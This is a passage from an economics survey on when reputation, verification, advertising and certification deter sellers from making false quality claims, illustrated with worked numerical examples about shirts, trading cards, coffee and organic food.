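With d = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the smallest h−b that deters a $10 lie is $3.58, compared with $2.22 when buyers make no mistakes. Part of the increase arises because honesty lowers the chance of exposure by 45 percentage points instead of 50. This effect alone would raise the figure to $2.47. The rest arises because even an honest firm may lose its future profits through buyers' mistakes, so it has less reason to give up $10 today to protect them.

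Mistakes also destroy good businesses. At a 5% chance per period, buyers wrongly abandon about 40% of honest firms within ten periods and 64% within 20. Buyers who respond by becoming more suspicious may make matters worse. Suppose they start to act on weaker evidence, so that d rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and e from 0.05 to 0.15. They catch more liars, but the profit needed for deterrence rises to $5.80. This is because honesty still reduces the chance of exposure by 45 percentage points, but honest firms don't survive as long.

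In *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), Rogerson shows that reputation can reward quality even when buyers sometimes misjudge it after use. Good firms have more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. Suppose two restaurants each attract 100 new regulars a month. If the better one loses 10% of its regulars each month, some through bad luck, and the other loses 20%, the first will end up with 1,000 regulars and the second with 500. Rogerson also finds that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. One likely reason is that a firm with high fixed costs needs a larger margin on each sale, and so loses more when a customer leaves.

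What people tell each other also matters. Rogerson finds that if they say only whether they plan to go back, their decisions create an externality, a side effect on others that they ignore. A diner deciding whether to return considers only their own next meal, but friends who hear of the decision also act on it. The externality disappears if people pass on their actual estimate of quality.

### When buyers blame the whole industry

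Suppose 20 equally large firms sell unlabelled shirts through the same shops. When one firm's shirts fade, buyers learn only that some shirts fade, and they pay a little less for all of them. The firm that lied bears a twentieth of the loss. For that firm to lose $1.11 per shirt, the industry must lose $22.22 for each shirt the firm sells. Spreading the loss across 20 firms weakens deterrence as much as a 5% chance of detection does.

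*Reputations, Market Structure, and the Choice of Quality Assurance Systems* (Carriquiry and Babcock, 2004) studies a similar problem in food markets. Processors sell products with a claimed attribute, such as eggs from free-range hens, and decide how strictly to check their suppliers. Stricter checks cost more and make the claim more likely to be true, but never guarantee it. Buyers discover only some of the failures, and they permanently stop trusting a processor after the first one they discover. If two processors share a reputation, a discovered failure by either ends the market for both.

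In one of the simulated cases, δ is 0.9 and buyers discover half of all failures. Solving the model's equations gives a 74% chance that the product is genuine if the two processors share a reputation, and 85% if each has its own. With a monopolist, the chance is 87%, because it has the whole market to lose and no competitor whose failure could benefit it.

A processor with a shared reputation gains little from strict checks if its competitor is careless, because the competitor will probably soon destroy the market for both. In the simulations, one processor's carelessness therefore makes the other more careless. When each has its own reputation, a processor facing a careless competitor instead becomes stricter, since it hopes to outlast the competitor and take over its customers.

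Carriquiry and Babcock argue that branding lets a firm keep the benefit of its own care. But in their model, a firm's expected profit falls when buyers get better at spotting failures, because it has to spend more on checks and is more likely to lose its customers. Firms may therefore want to brand their products but be reluctant to make their claims easy to check.

### Why buyers report too little

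Kido and Ohtsubo assume that a false description leads to negative feedback. In *Reputation Failure* (2019), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel disputes the general assumption that information about bad sellers spreads by itself. A review takes time to write and may provoke a lawsuit from the seller, while nearly all the benefit goes to later buyers. Reviews are therefore a public good that anyone can use without paying, so people write too few of them.

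Arbel cites one study in which 15 of every 1,000 customers wrote a review, and a more optimistic estimate of one in ten. Arbel found that the median Amazon electronics product with at least one review had only two. On eBay, customer service received three times as many complaints as there were negative reviews.

The effect of a low reporting rate depends on how much a seller sells. If 15 in 1,000 cheated buyers report the lie, a shirt firm that cheats 100 customers in a period has a 78% chance of receiving at least one report, while a firm that cheats ten has a 14% chance. If one report is enough to warn everyone, the prospect of losing $1.43 per shirt is enough to deter the larger firm, but the smaller one must face a loss of $7.92. However, a single report may be a mistake or a competitor's invention. If buyers wait for three reports in the same period, the larger firm's chance of exposure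 drops to 19%, and the loss needed to deter it rises to $5.84 per shirt. Buyers who want to avoid ruining honest sellers therefore have to let more liars escape, especially when reports are scarce.

The reviews people do write are also unrepresentative. Arbel argues that very good and very bad experiences move people to write, while ordinary ones do not. More than 72% of products on Amazon average four stars or more, and middling reviews are rare. This might mean that bad products disappear or that people choose products they expect to like. Arbel's best evidence against these explanations is an experiment in which 218 people reviewed a product that Amazon also sold. Their ratings clustered around the middle, unlike the product's ratings on Amazon. If this pattern is general, sellers who exaggerate slightly have little to fear, because buyers are least likely to report mild disappointment.

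Some reviewers also misreport what they experienced. When eBay allowed buyers and sellers to rate each other, some buyers gave undeserved praise for fear of retaliation. Some sellers have paid for fake reviews.

A legal change in Los Angeles suggests that word of mouth can fail even when buyers have strong reasons to talk. Food poisoning is memorable, and other diners want to hear about it. Yet hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell sharply when the law made restaurants disclose their hygiene ratings. Arbel takes this as a sign that diners had not been learning enough from each other, but accepts that other explanations are possible.

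Paid information does not fully solve the problem. Shapiro notes that buyers can pass it on for free, which leaves the publisher with too little revenue. Informed buyers push sellers to improve quality for everyone, but they ignore this benefit when deciding whether to pay. Buyers may also suspect that a producer has bribed the publisher.

### Platforms and competitors as investigators

Buyers may not need to supply all the information themselves, because others can profit from supplying it. An online marketplace earns money from every sale and earns more if customers trust its ratings, whereas a single reviewer gains almost nothing. Arbel accepts this argument up to a point. Amazon uses software to detect suspicious reviews and sues people who break its rules, even though honest reviews can reduce its sales of particular products.

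The argument is strongest for deception that would drive customers away from the platform if it continued, and weaker where the platform profits from the deception and customers are unlikely to notice. Arbel cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Amazon gave a prominent position to its own products or those of companies that paid for its services about three-quarters of the time. A customer who receives a slightly worse product as a result has no easy way of knowing. Platforms also lack a court's power to investigate. For example, TripAdvisor bans hotel owners' relatives from writing reviews but can do little to enforce the ban.

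Competitors have a more direct reason to expose a liar. In Carriquiry and Babcock's simulated market, when two processors are equally strict and one loses its customers, the other's profit per period rises to 2.25 times its previous level. The processors in the model cannot investigate each other, but this gain shows how much an investigation could be worth. If the two shared a reputation, exposing one would ruin both. And in a market with 20 firms, the one that paid for the investigation would share the liar's customers with 18 others. Competitors are therefore most likely to investigate when there are few of them and buyers can tell them apart.

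Competitors also have a reason to make false accusations. In 2013, Samsung was fined $340,000 for paying for fake reviews, some of which criticised other companies' products. A competitor's accusation helps buyers most when they or someone they trust can check it.

### When checking is itself a choice

Some lies can be uncovered only if buyers pay for a check. That money is wasted if all sellers are honest, but if nobody checks, sellers can lie without being caught.

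Suppose one of the shirt firm's many customers can pay $1 to test a shirt before buying it, and would lose $10 by buying one that fades. Everyone hears the result, and only a test can reveal a lie. The customer will test only if the chance of a lie is at least 10%. In equilibrium, the firm lies 10% of the time, and the customer tests just often enough to make lying and honesty equally profitable. The customer tests half the time if exposure would cost the firm $2.22 per shirt in each later period, and a tenth of the time if it would cost $11.11. The larger market penalty reduces spending on tests, but the firm still lies 10% of the time.

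*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) adds reputation to a model in which a sender may deceive a receiver, who can find out only by paying for a check. Some senders are always honest and some receivers always check, but neither side knows at first which type it faces. The receiver checks when their belief in the sender's honesty is low enough, and a check that confirms the sender's claim strengthens that belief. Checks therefore become rarer as the sender builds a good record. If the receiver trusts the sender without checking, the sender's reputation does not improve, because no one learns whether the claim was true.

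Lukyanov also finds that a temporary punishment can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship. In the shirt example, a firm would lose $5 per shirt in each period without customers, so the prospect of three such periods is enough to deter a $10 lie if detection is certain. A temporary punishment is also better when buyers make mistakes, because an honest firm can recover from it.

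Checks are sometimes inconclusive. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025), a model of inspections in public programmes, shows that this has the same effect on incentives as making conclusive checks proportionally less often. The chance d can therefore be small even when each step towards exposure seems fairly likely. With a 50% chance that a buyer checks, a 50% chance that the check is conclusive and a 20% chance that the buyer then tells others, d is only 5%.

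Buyers also differ in how much they check. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a buyer may skip a final check that takes more effort, such as phoning the seller after reading its web page, if they value the product less or expect the seller to pass. A lie that only the final check would reveal can then go unnoticed by many customers. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) adds that inspecting a product for quality has no value if buyers can already infer what the seller knows from the price. If a liar charges the same price as an honest seller, buyers cannot tell them apart by price, so checking becomes worthwhile again.

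*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) finds that making checks cheaper can harm buyers. In its model, a sender decides how much information to make public, and the audience then decides whether to investigate further. When investigation becomes cheaper, the sender may publish less and leave the audience to find out more for itself. The extra investigation does not always make up for the missing information, and in some cases both sides end up worse off.

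## Signalling models: when buyers can believe a free claim

Signalling models study sellers who already know the quality of what they are selling and can decide only what to tell buyers. The owner of a worn trading card is in this position, whereas the shirt firm decides how good its shirts will be when it chooses the dye. Because describing a card is free, buyers have reason to believe the description only if a false one hurts the seller later.

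### A fixed penalty for lying

Suppose a false claim costs the seller a fixed amount K and a true claim costs nothing. As with the trading cards, a seller with poor goods stays silent if K is at least as large as the gain from a lie that buyers believe. If K is smaller, some sellers lie.

*False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) works out the result for a monopolist that sets its own price and whose product may be good or poor. Suppose production costs nothing and half of all such products are good. Buyers' valuations of a poor product are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each buyer values a good one at $150 more. A firm that admits its product is poor does best by charging $50. Half the buyers accept, so it earns $25 per potential buyer. A firm that buyers know to be good charges $150 and sells to everyone. A poor firm therefore gains $125 from a lie that buyers believe, and it stays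 honest if K is at least that much.

If the penalty K is below about $52, every poor firm lies and buyers learn nothing from the claim. If K is higher than that but still too low to deter all lying, poor firms lie some of the time. At K = $75, half of them lie, so two-thirds of claims are true. A firm that makes the claim can then charge $100 and sell to everyone. A liar keeps $25 after the penalty, the same as an honest firm with a poor product.

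Raising K within this middle range leaves poor firms no worse off. Fewer of them lie, so buyers trust the claim more and pay a higher price, which offsets the higher penalty. Good firms earn $25 + K, so each extra dollar of penalty for lying raises their profit by a dollar.

In Rhodes and Wilson's model, a policymaker sets K, the penalty for a false claim. If no court or regulator sets a penalty, K has to come from the profit that the liar loses on later sales.

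### Reputation as the penalty

In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a seller's public record, ρ, ranges from 0 to 1. A false description costs the seller φρ in future profit, where φ is the penalty per unit of ρ, so sellers with better records lose more.

A good item is worth V to buyers and a poor one is worth nothing. An item without a description sells for π₀V, where π₀ is again the prior. If buyers believe every description, the owner of a poor item receives V − φρ by lying and π₀V by staying silent. Silence is at least as profitable if V − φρ ≤ π₀V, which gives

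V ≤ φρ/(1−π₀).

The gain from lying, (1−π₀)V, increases with the value of the item, but the penalty depends only on the seller's record. Buyers can therefore fully believe a free claim only if the item is worth less than a certain amount. With φ = 0.5, π₀ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 and the limit is 0.25/0.7, or about 0.357. If one unit of money is $100, buyers can fully believe this seller about cards worth up to roughly $36. For a seller with a perfect record, the limit is about $71.

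Above the limit, some owners of poor cards lie. Let p be the buyers' belief that a card described as good really is good. The market settles when lying and silence are equally profitable, so that pV − φρ = π₀V. Dividing by V gives

p = π₀ + φρ/V.

For a card worth 0.5, or $50, the belief is 0.3 + 0.25/0.5 = 0.8. The table shows the results for the same seller and cards of different values, assuming no certifier is available.

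| Value of a good card | Belief in the description | Poor cards described as good | Price without description | Price with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 100% | none | $9 | $30 |
| $50 | 80% | 11% | $15 | $40 |
| $100 | 55% | 35% | $30 | $55 |
| $500 | 35% | 80% | $150 | $175 |

Above the limit, the description always adds $25 to the price, the amount the seller would lose by lying. On a $50 card, this more than doubles the price. On a $500 card, the description raises buyers' belief that the card is good only from 30% to 35%, because $25 is a small penalty compared with the gain from lying. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, owners of good cards can also pay for certification, and they prefer to do so when the card is valuable.

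### What the reputation model assumes

Kido and Ohtsubo assume that buyers detect every false description. If buyers detect only half, the limit halves, from about $36 to $18. The limit would also be lower, at φρ, or $25, if buyers inferred that a card without a description must be poor.

Kido and Ohtsubo's most important assumption is that a detected lie brings a loss of φρ, an amount they do not derive from the choices of later buyers. In the deterrence condition, the corresponding loss is [δd/(1−δ)](h−b). With δ = 0.9 and certain detection, a loss of $25 means the seller earns $2.78 less in every later period. Whether buyers would reduce the seller's profit by that much depends on what they conclude from the lie.

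The model does give sellers a reason to care about their reputation, because the quality of each listing is drawn anew. A seller with a worn card today may have a good one tomorrow and will want buyers to believe the description. But being believed may not raise the seller's total earnings. Suppose a seller has 100 cards, of which 30 are worth $100 each and the rest are worthless. If buyers trust the descriptions and so know which cards are good, the seller earns $3,000 from those cards and nothing from the rest. If buyers ignore the descriptions, they pay the average value of $30 for each of the 100 cards, which also comes to $3,000, so this seller would lose no money by being caught in a false claim.

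With Kido and Ohtsubo's fixed price for silence, the trusted seller would earn $5,100, but the extra $2,100 would come from buyers paying $30 each for 70 cards they could have inferred were worthless.

Trust is valuable to the seller if it prevents waste. Suppose that posting a card costs $10. A trusted seller posts only the 30 good cards and makes $2,700 after postage. A distrusted seller has to sell all 100 cards at $30 and makes $2,000. The $700 difference makes trust worth $7 per card. For a seller with one card per period and a δ of 0.9, exposure costs $63 in future profit, which is less than the $90 gained by selling a poor card as a good one, so the seller lies. With a δ of 0.95, exposure costs $133 and honesty is more profitable.

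Other models also assume the loss. *Misrepresentation of Credence Goods and Channel Design* (Cohen-Vernik, Yildirim and Mittal, 2015) studies retailers who examine a manufacturer's product and tell customers how good it is. A retailer suffers a fixed reputation loss whenever customers discover that its description was wrong. Customers cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so the loss is the same for both. If good and poor products are equally common and the examination is right 90% of the time, one in ten products that an honest retailer recommends will be poor. The penalty for lying therefore also discourages some honest recommendations.

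### How new sellers can get stuck

Kido and Ohtsubo also let reputation change over time. Each sale of a good card raises the seller's reputation, and each detected lie lowers it by the same amount. If σ is the share of poor cards that the seller describes as good, reputation changes at a rate proportional to

π₀ − (1−π₀)σ.

Reputation neither rises nor falls when the seller makes as many false claims as true ones. Buyers then believe a claim with probability ½, so π₀ + φρ/V = ½. The turning point is therefore

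ρ* = V(½−π₀)/φ.

For cards worth $50, with the same φ and π₀ as before, this is 0.2. A seller with a reputation of 0.1 makes 30 true claims and 45 false ones for every 100 cards, so their reputation falls. They then have less to lose and lie more often, until their reputation reaches zero and stays there. A seller with equally good cards who starts at 0.3 makes 30 true claims and 20 false ones, so their reputation grows, and eventually they stop lying and become fully trusted.

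The trap exists only if fewer than half of the cards are good, and it is larger for more valuable cards. At $100 per card, the turning point is a reputation of 0.4. The formula implies that a seller with a reputation of 0.1 could build it up by selling cards worth less than $25 before moving on to more expensive ones. A seller with no reputation cannot do this, because they lose nothing by lying, whatever the card is worth. In the model, such sellers can escape the trap through certification.

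The result depends on sellers not planning ahead. In each period, they compare the gain from lying with the reputation they would lose now, and ignore the profit that a better reputation would bring later. New firms in Shapiro's model accept early losses because they expect to earn a premium once buyers trust them. A card seller who reasoned this way might be honest even at a reputation of 0.1, so the trap is more plausible for casual sellers than for those building a business. Kido and Ohtsubo have not tested this prediction, because their eBay data do not follow individual sellers over time.

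### When quality is permanent

A card seller regularly receives new stock, but some sellers cannot change the quality of what they sell. Suppose that a firm's machines can make only shirts that fade. If it admits this, it earns $3 per shirt. If it claims that the colour will last, it earns $13 per shirt until buyers find out that the shirts fade. Buyers then know what an honest firm would have told them at the start. If they treat the liar like any honest seller of fading shirts, it goes back to earning $3.

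The profit from honesty (h) and the profit after exposure (b) are then both $3, so h − b = 0 and the deterrence condition becomes G ≤ 0. The firm loses nothing by lying, however quickly buyers detect the lie and however much the firm values future profit. Faster detection shortens the time it earns the extra $10, but never makes it worse off than an honest firm with the same shirts.

This problem does not arise in the repeat-purchase models, because the firm in those models can make colourfast shirts and earns a premium for doing so. A firm that can make only fading shirts has no such premium to lose. The threat of exposure can deter it from lying only if it would lose something that an honest seller of the same shirts would keep.

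This could be profit from other honest business. Suppose the firm also sells good socks and earns $2 per period from customers who rely on its word about them. If they stop buying the socks when they learn about the shirts, h − b is $2. With δ = 0.9 and certain detection, this deters a gain of up to $18 per period. But sock buyers need a reason to connect the two products, a problem umbrella brands also face.

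The firm could also lose assets it has invested in. If it could have sold its brand name for $25, and nobody will buy the name of an exposed liar, it loses more than it gains from a single $10 lie. Here too, buyers must avoid the liar's name more than they avoid the name of an honest firm that sells fading shirts. They might do so because they also rely on the seller's word about the size or the fabric, or because they want to punish lying.

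A firm that buyers believe to be good may lose little from one bad product. Rasmusen and Perri point out this problem in two 1999 models, one by Tadelis and one by Mailath and Samuelson. Suppose that good firms disappoint 5% of customers and poor firms disappoint 50%. Buyers who are 99% sure that a firm is good will still be about 91% sure after one disappointment. If they pay in proportion to their belief, the price falls by only about 8%. Hörner, also in 1999, showed that the penalty can be much larger if buyers choose among many firms. If another firm charges the same price and buyers are still 99% sure of it, they will switch, and the first firm will lose the whole sale.

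### Advertising as evidence of repeat sales

A firm whose products are always poor may have nothing to lose once buyers find out, but it can still fail to recover money it has already spent. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that heavy advertising can therefore be a sign of quality, even if the advertisements contain no useful information. Advertising attracts first-time customers to good and poor products alike, but more of them come back to a good one. If the campaign is expensive enough, only a firm that expects these repeat sales can recover the cost.

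Milgrom and Roberts (1984) formalized this idea for a new experience good, where the introductory price and the advertising budget can both be signals. For example, a new brand of coffee might sell to 100 customers at a profit of $10 each if buyers think it is good. All 100 buy again if the coffee is in fact good, but only 40 do if it is poor. If buyers think the coffee is poor, they pay less and fewer of them try it.

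| | Good coffee | Poor coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if buyers think it is good: first sales | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit if buyers think it is good: repeat sales | $1,000 | $400 |
| Profit if buyers think it is poor: first sales | $200 | $200 |
| Profit if buyers think it is poor: repeat sales | $500 | $100 |
| Gain if buyers think it is good | $1,300 | $1,100 |

A campaign that costs between $1,100 and $1,300 is worthwhile for the good brand but not for the poor one. Buyers who see such a campaign can conclude that the coffee is good. The good brand has no reason to spend more than the $1,100 needed to stop the poor brand from copying it.

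Richard Schmalensee's reply, published in 1978, concerns firms that do not want repeat customers. Suppose poor coffee costs $8 less to make, so a firm earns $18 on each packet it passes off as good. It can advertise, sell 100 packets for a profit of $1,800 before advertising costs, and close before customers would buy again. A good brand would have to spend at least $1,800 on advertising to deter this firm from imitating it, but it gains only $1,300 from being recognised as good. Buyers can no longer take heavy advertising as a sign of quality.

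More repeat sales can restore the signal. Each further round of purchases adds $500 to the good brand's gain, if the firm ignores interest. With five rounds instead of one, the brand's gain is $3,300, and it can afford a campaign that a short-lived firm cannot match. Conspicuous spending works for a similar reason in Rasmusen and Perri's model.

Kihlstrom and Riordan show that whether advertising can signal quality also depends on what happens to good firms that do not advertise. In their first model, these firms eventually earn a good reputation anyway. Advertising can then signal quality only if good products require investments that raise a firm's fixed costs without raising the cost of each additional unit. In their second model, firms that do not advertise never acquire a reputation, so a good firm has more to gain from advertising. Advertising may then signal quality even if each unit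 of the poor product is somewhat cheaper to make.

Honest firms may also close before their customers return. *Does Competition Increase Advertising?* (Lai and Ng, 2023) adds this risk to Milgrom and Roberts's model. If both coffee brands have a 50% chance of closing after their first sales, the good brand's gain falls to $1,050 and the poor brand's to $950. The good brand now has to spend only $950 to distinguish itself. If both are certain to close, each gains $800, so no campaign can distinguish them.

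In this example, firms advertise less when their risk of closing rises, but in Lai and Ng's full model, where firms also adjust their prices, they can advertise more. This is more likely when the risk rises more for poor firms than for good ones and quality is expensive to produce. Lai and Ng suggest that this may help explain why studies disagree about whether competition increases advertising. A company's advertising budget is therefore an unreliable measure of how much repeat business it expects.

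### When buyers doubt and check claims

A seller's temptation to lie also depends on how buyers react to a claim before they pay. *Deceptive Advertising and Consumer Verification* (Xiang and Song, 2020) studies buyers who expect some exaggeration, discount the seller's claims and may check them against other information. It finds that a monopolist with a low-quality product has a stronger incentive to deceive when buyers already have a favourable opinion of the product.

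In a simple example, a good product is worth $60 to a buyer and sells for $50. A poor one is worth $10, and a seller who admits that it is poor can charge $10 for it. The buyer can check the seller's claim for $4 before paying. A buyer who pays $50 for a poor product loses $40, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a lie is at least 10%.

If 95% of products are good, buyers don't check claims, because at most 5% of them can be false. Every seller of a poor product therefore lies. If only 60% are good, buyers would check every claim if all the sellers of poor products lied. In equilibrium, about one in six of these sellers lies and buyers check 80% of claims. A liar then makes a sale 20% of the time and earns $10 on average, the same as from telling the truth.

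A favourable prior therefore makes each seller of a poor product more likely to lie, but it does not necessarily increase the total number of lies. In the example, about 5 in every 100 products carry a false claim when the prior is 95%, compared with about 7 when it is 60%.

In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a more favourable prior reduces the temptation to lie, the opposite of the result in the checking example. If the prior rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the highest value at which buyers fully believe a claim rises from about $36 to $50. This happens because an honest seller with a poor product can stay silent and receive a price based on the prior, so a higher prior leaves less to gain by lying. In the checking example, an honest seller has to admit that the poor product is worth $10, whatever buyers previously believed.

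Rhodes and Wilson's model shows the same effect without any checking. At a penalty of $75, half of the firms with poor products lie if 50% of products are good, but all of them lie if 80% are good. A penalty of $125 keeps every firm honest in both cases.

Greater scepticism among customers does not always reduce lying. In a model by Cohen-Vernik and colleagues, some customers discount what a retailer tells them, and the effect of their scepticism on misrepresentation depends on how bad the low-quality product is.

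Free claims can sometimes inform buyers even if lying has no direct penalty. *Cheap-Talk Advertising and Misrepresentation in Vertically Differentiated Markets* models a firm that advertises to attract buyers who must spend time or money to visit it. The lowest-quality firms exaggerate, but they also want buyers to expect an affordable price, which gives them a reason not to claim the highest quality. Buyers can therefore still learn something from the advertisement.

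*Pre-purchase Information Acquisition and Credible Advertising* studies buyers who can learn, before paying, how much they would value a product. What they learn can make them differ more in what they are willing to pay, which makes it harder for the firm to set a price that captures most of the value. Higher quality can therefore reduce the firm's profit. Because a firm does not always gain by making its product seem better, buyers may be able to believe some of its claims.

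## Certification models: claims that buyers cannot check

Shoppers cannot tell whether food is organic by eating it, so a farm that sells ordinary carrots as organic need not fear that customers will notice and stop buying.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods* (McCluskey, 2000) examines what is needed, besides repeat purchase, to keep organic producers honest. A producer in the model decides whether to call its food organic and whether to use organic methods, which cost more. If customers' own experience is the only way to expose a lie, the chance of detection, d, is zero. The right-hand side of the deterrence condition, [δd/(1−δ)](h−b), is then also zero, so lying is profitable if it saves any money, however often people buy.

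McCluskey therefore adds a monitor, such as a government laboratory or an environmental group, that checks the producer accurately with some probability in each period. Customers buy from the producer until the monitor catches it making a false claim, and then never buy from it again. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of an accurate check, multiplied by δ/(1−δ) and by the profit from genuine organic food, exceeds what the producer would save by using conventional methods. This is the deterrence condition where d is the chance of an accurate check and b is zero.

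Suppose a box of vegetables labeled organic sells for $30. The vegetables cost $26 to grow organically and $20 to grow conventionally, so h is $4 and G is $6.

| Profit per organic box (h) | Saving from cheating (G) | Weight on next period (δ) | Smallest chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 0.9 | 17% |
| $4 | $12 | 0.9 | 33% |
| $1 | $6 | 0.9 | 67% |
| $4 | $6 | 0.5 | none is enough |

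In the last row, the producer cares so little about future sales that even constant monitoring would not deter it from lying. McCluskey concludes that high-quality credence goods need both repeat purchase and third-party monitoring. Monitoring supplies d, while repeat purchase gives the producer future profit to lose. The conclusion depends on lost sales being the only penalty. A large enough fine could deter even a producer who sells only once, if somebody detects the lie.

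McCluskey mentions two cases that fit this account. In 1996 the president of Glacial Ridge Foods, a Minnesota wholesaler, confessed to investigators that the firm had been selling ordinary beans and barley as organic. Two years later Petrou Foods, a San Diego olive processor, pleaded no contest to theft charges over false organic labels.

A producer can try to supply the missing evidence itself, for instance by inviting customers to visit the farm, but this helps only if some of them go and know what to look for. Retailers may also check suppliers on their customers' behalf. Otherwise somebody has to pay for a monitor, whose findings, like reviews, are a public good. McCluskey suggests that a tax on producers or consumers could cover the cost.

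The model assumes that a customer who buys falsely labeled organic food and never finds out is as satisfied as one who bought the real thing. Oddly, this implies that people will buy food they expect to be falsely labeled if the chance of discovery is low enough. If such a purchase brings $6 of satisfaction, and discovering the fraud turns this into a $3 loss, they will buy as long as that chance is below two-thirds. This may describe someone who buys dolphin-safe tuna to avoid offending a friend, an example McCluskey gives, but it doesn't fit a buyer who wants to avoid pesticides.

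### Compulsory certification

McCluskey's producer does not choose whether to be monitored, but many firms can either pay for a certificate or print a claim on the packet without one. Garrido, Espínola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia (2020) model this choice in *Can Mandatory Certification Promote Greenwashing?*. Their firm knows whether its product is green and can make a certified claim, an uncertified claim or no claim. It faces a penalty, K, if it makes a false claim.

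Buyers can fully believe an uncertified claim if

price ≤ cost of the claim + K.

A firm with a conventional product would then gain nothing by making the claim. The corresponding condition for certified claims is

price ≤ a conventional firm's certification cost + K.

In either case, a green firm must also be able to make the claim and still profit.

Suppose the price is $10, an uncertified claim costs $2, and K, the penalty for a false claim, is $9. A conventional firm that lied would collect $10 and lose $11, so buyers can believe the claim. Certification costs a green firm $4 and a conventional firm $8, so certified claims are credible too. A green firm keeps $8 if it makes an uncertified claim and $6 if it certifies, so a law banning uncertified claims would cost it $2 and give buyers no new information. If certification cost a green firm more than $10, the law would stop it from making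 any claim, and buyers would lose information.

Certification is useful when the penalty is smaller. If K is $5, a conventional firm gains $3 by making a false uncertified claim but would still lose money by certifying. Green firms then have a reason to certify even without any law, because buyers cannot fully trust uncertified claims.

Compulsory certification can also spread false claims if certificates are easy to get. Suppose an uncertified claim requires a $6 advertising campaign, while a lax certifier approves a conventional product for $3. With K at $5, lying costs $11 without a certificate and $8 with one. At a price of $10, lying is profitable only with a certificate, so only uncertified claims are credible. If the law requires certificates, conventional firms will buy them too, and their false claims will succeed as long as enough products are green for buyers to keep paying $10.

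Garrido and her co-authors also find that changes in how buyers perceive products do not necessarily help information reach them. The conditions suggest one reason. If buyers come to value green products more and the price in the original example rises from $10 to $12, sellers can profit from making a false uncertified claim, so buyers can no longer fully trust uncertified claims.

K is a legal penalty in this model, and the question of how buyers learn from exposure is left to later work. A market penalty could replace K only if somebody exposed the false claim. The vegetable farm, which earns $4 per box by staying honest, would face an expected loss of $9 if monitors caught a quarter of false claims. Without monitors, it would lose nothing, and the law would have to supply all of K.

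### When a certificate replaces reputation

In Kido and Ohtsubo's model of trading cards, poor cards cannot pass a certifier's inspection, so a certificate is as convincing from an unknown seller as from a famous one. The seller pays a fixed fee, c. The owner of a good card therefore receives V − c with a certificate. Once the card is too valuable for buyers to believe the seller's own description completely, that description brings π₀V + φρ. Certification is the better choice if

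V > (φρ + c)/(1−π₀).

With a fee of $20 and the same values of φ and π₀ as before, a seller with no reputation should certify cards worth more than about $29. The threshold rises to about $64 for a seller with a reputation of 0.5 and $100 for one with a perfect record. For a $100 card, the seller with a reputation of 0.5 would receive $80 after the fee by certifying it and $55 with a free description. For a $50 card, the same seller should use the free description, which would bring in $40 instead of $30.

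The eBay listings show a similar division. Sellers used certificates more for valuable cards, and the value at which certificates overtook free descriptions was higher for sellers with better reputations. Sellers with better reputations also charged higher prices for cards they described themselves. They charged relatively less for certified cards, which the model does not predict. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that these sellers accept lower margins to sell more. Because the data compare different sellers at one time, they cannot show that reputation caused any of these differences.

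If buyers detect only a fraction d of false descriptions, the expected penalty falls from φρ to dφρ. When buyers can never detect that a claim is false, d is zero and the boundary is $29 for everybody. A good reputation then doesn't make a seller's own description credible. Owners of cards worth more than $29 need a certificate to convince buyers, and owners of cheaper cards have no affordable way to do so.

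A certificate can also help a new seller out of the low-reputation trap. A seller of $50 cards who starts with no reputation will certify good cards until their reputation reaches 0.3. After that, free descriptions are more profitable, and because 0.3 is above the turning point of 0.2, the reputation keeps growing. A seller of $35 cards stops certifying at 0.09, below the turning point of 0.14. False descriptions then pull the reputation back down, and the seller gets stuck at 0.09. In the model, certification removes the trap completely only if the fee is less than half the value of a good card.

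### Fraud where certification is voluntary

In many markets, certified products compete with products whose makers claim the same quality without proof. Arguedas and Blanco (2025), in *On fraud and certification of green production*, study a firm that can sell a standard product, sell a green one with or without a certificate, or pass off the standard product as green. They find that cheaper green production and more expensive certification can each make fraud more likely.

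An earlier version, *Incentives for Voluntary Practices, Fraud, and Certification* (2014), explains how this happens with a single seller. Buyers know the extra cost of making the green product, but not how much this firm would lose from fraud through fines, boycotts and lost trust. They assume that the firm is honest if it would lose more from fraud than the extra cost of green production. If the loss is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100 per unit and green production costs an extra $20, buyers put the chance that an uncertified claim is true at 80%.

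Suppose every buyer would pay $10 for the standard product, which costs nothing to make. The extra amount buyers would pay for a green one is spread evenly from $0 to $100. The firm's actual cost of fraud is $10 per unit, and a certificate costs $3. The table shows the firm's profit per potential buyer.

| Extra cost of green production | Trust in uncertified claims | Standard | Green, uncertified | Fraud | Green, certified |
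|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 95% | $10.0 | $26.3 | $23.7 | $26.0 |
| $20 | 80% | $10.0 | $15.3 | $19.7 | $18.9 |
| $42 | 58% | $10.0 | $2.9 | $10.1 | $10.6 |
| $50 | 50% | $10.0 | $0.5 | $4.5 | $8.1 |

Fraud is the most profitable choice only when green production costs $20. At $5, making the green product is cheaper than committing fraud. At $50, buyers trust uncertified claims so little that the firm earns more by selling the standard product as standard. The firm would still earn more this way even if fraud cost nothing, which differs from the usual prediction that people break a rule whenever breaking it is cheaper than complying.

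A subsidy for green production can therefore encourage fraud. If it cuts the extra cost from $42 to $20, this firm switches from selling a certified green product to selling one it falsely claims is green. Buyers expect more honesty when green production costs less, so they pay more for uncertified claims, and the firm exploits their trust. More expensive certification can also encourage fraud. At an extra cost of $42, raising the price of the certificate from $3 to $5 cuts the profit from certification to $9.90, so fraud becomes the more profitable choice.

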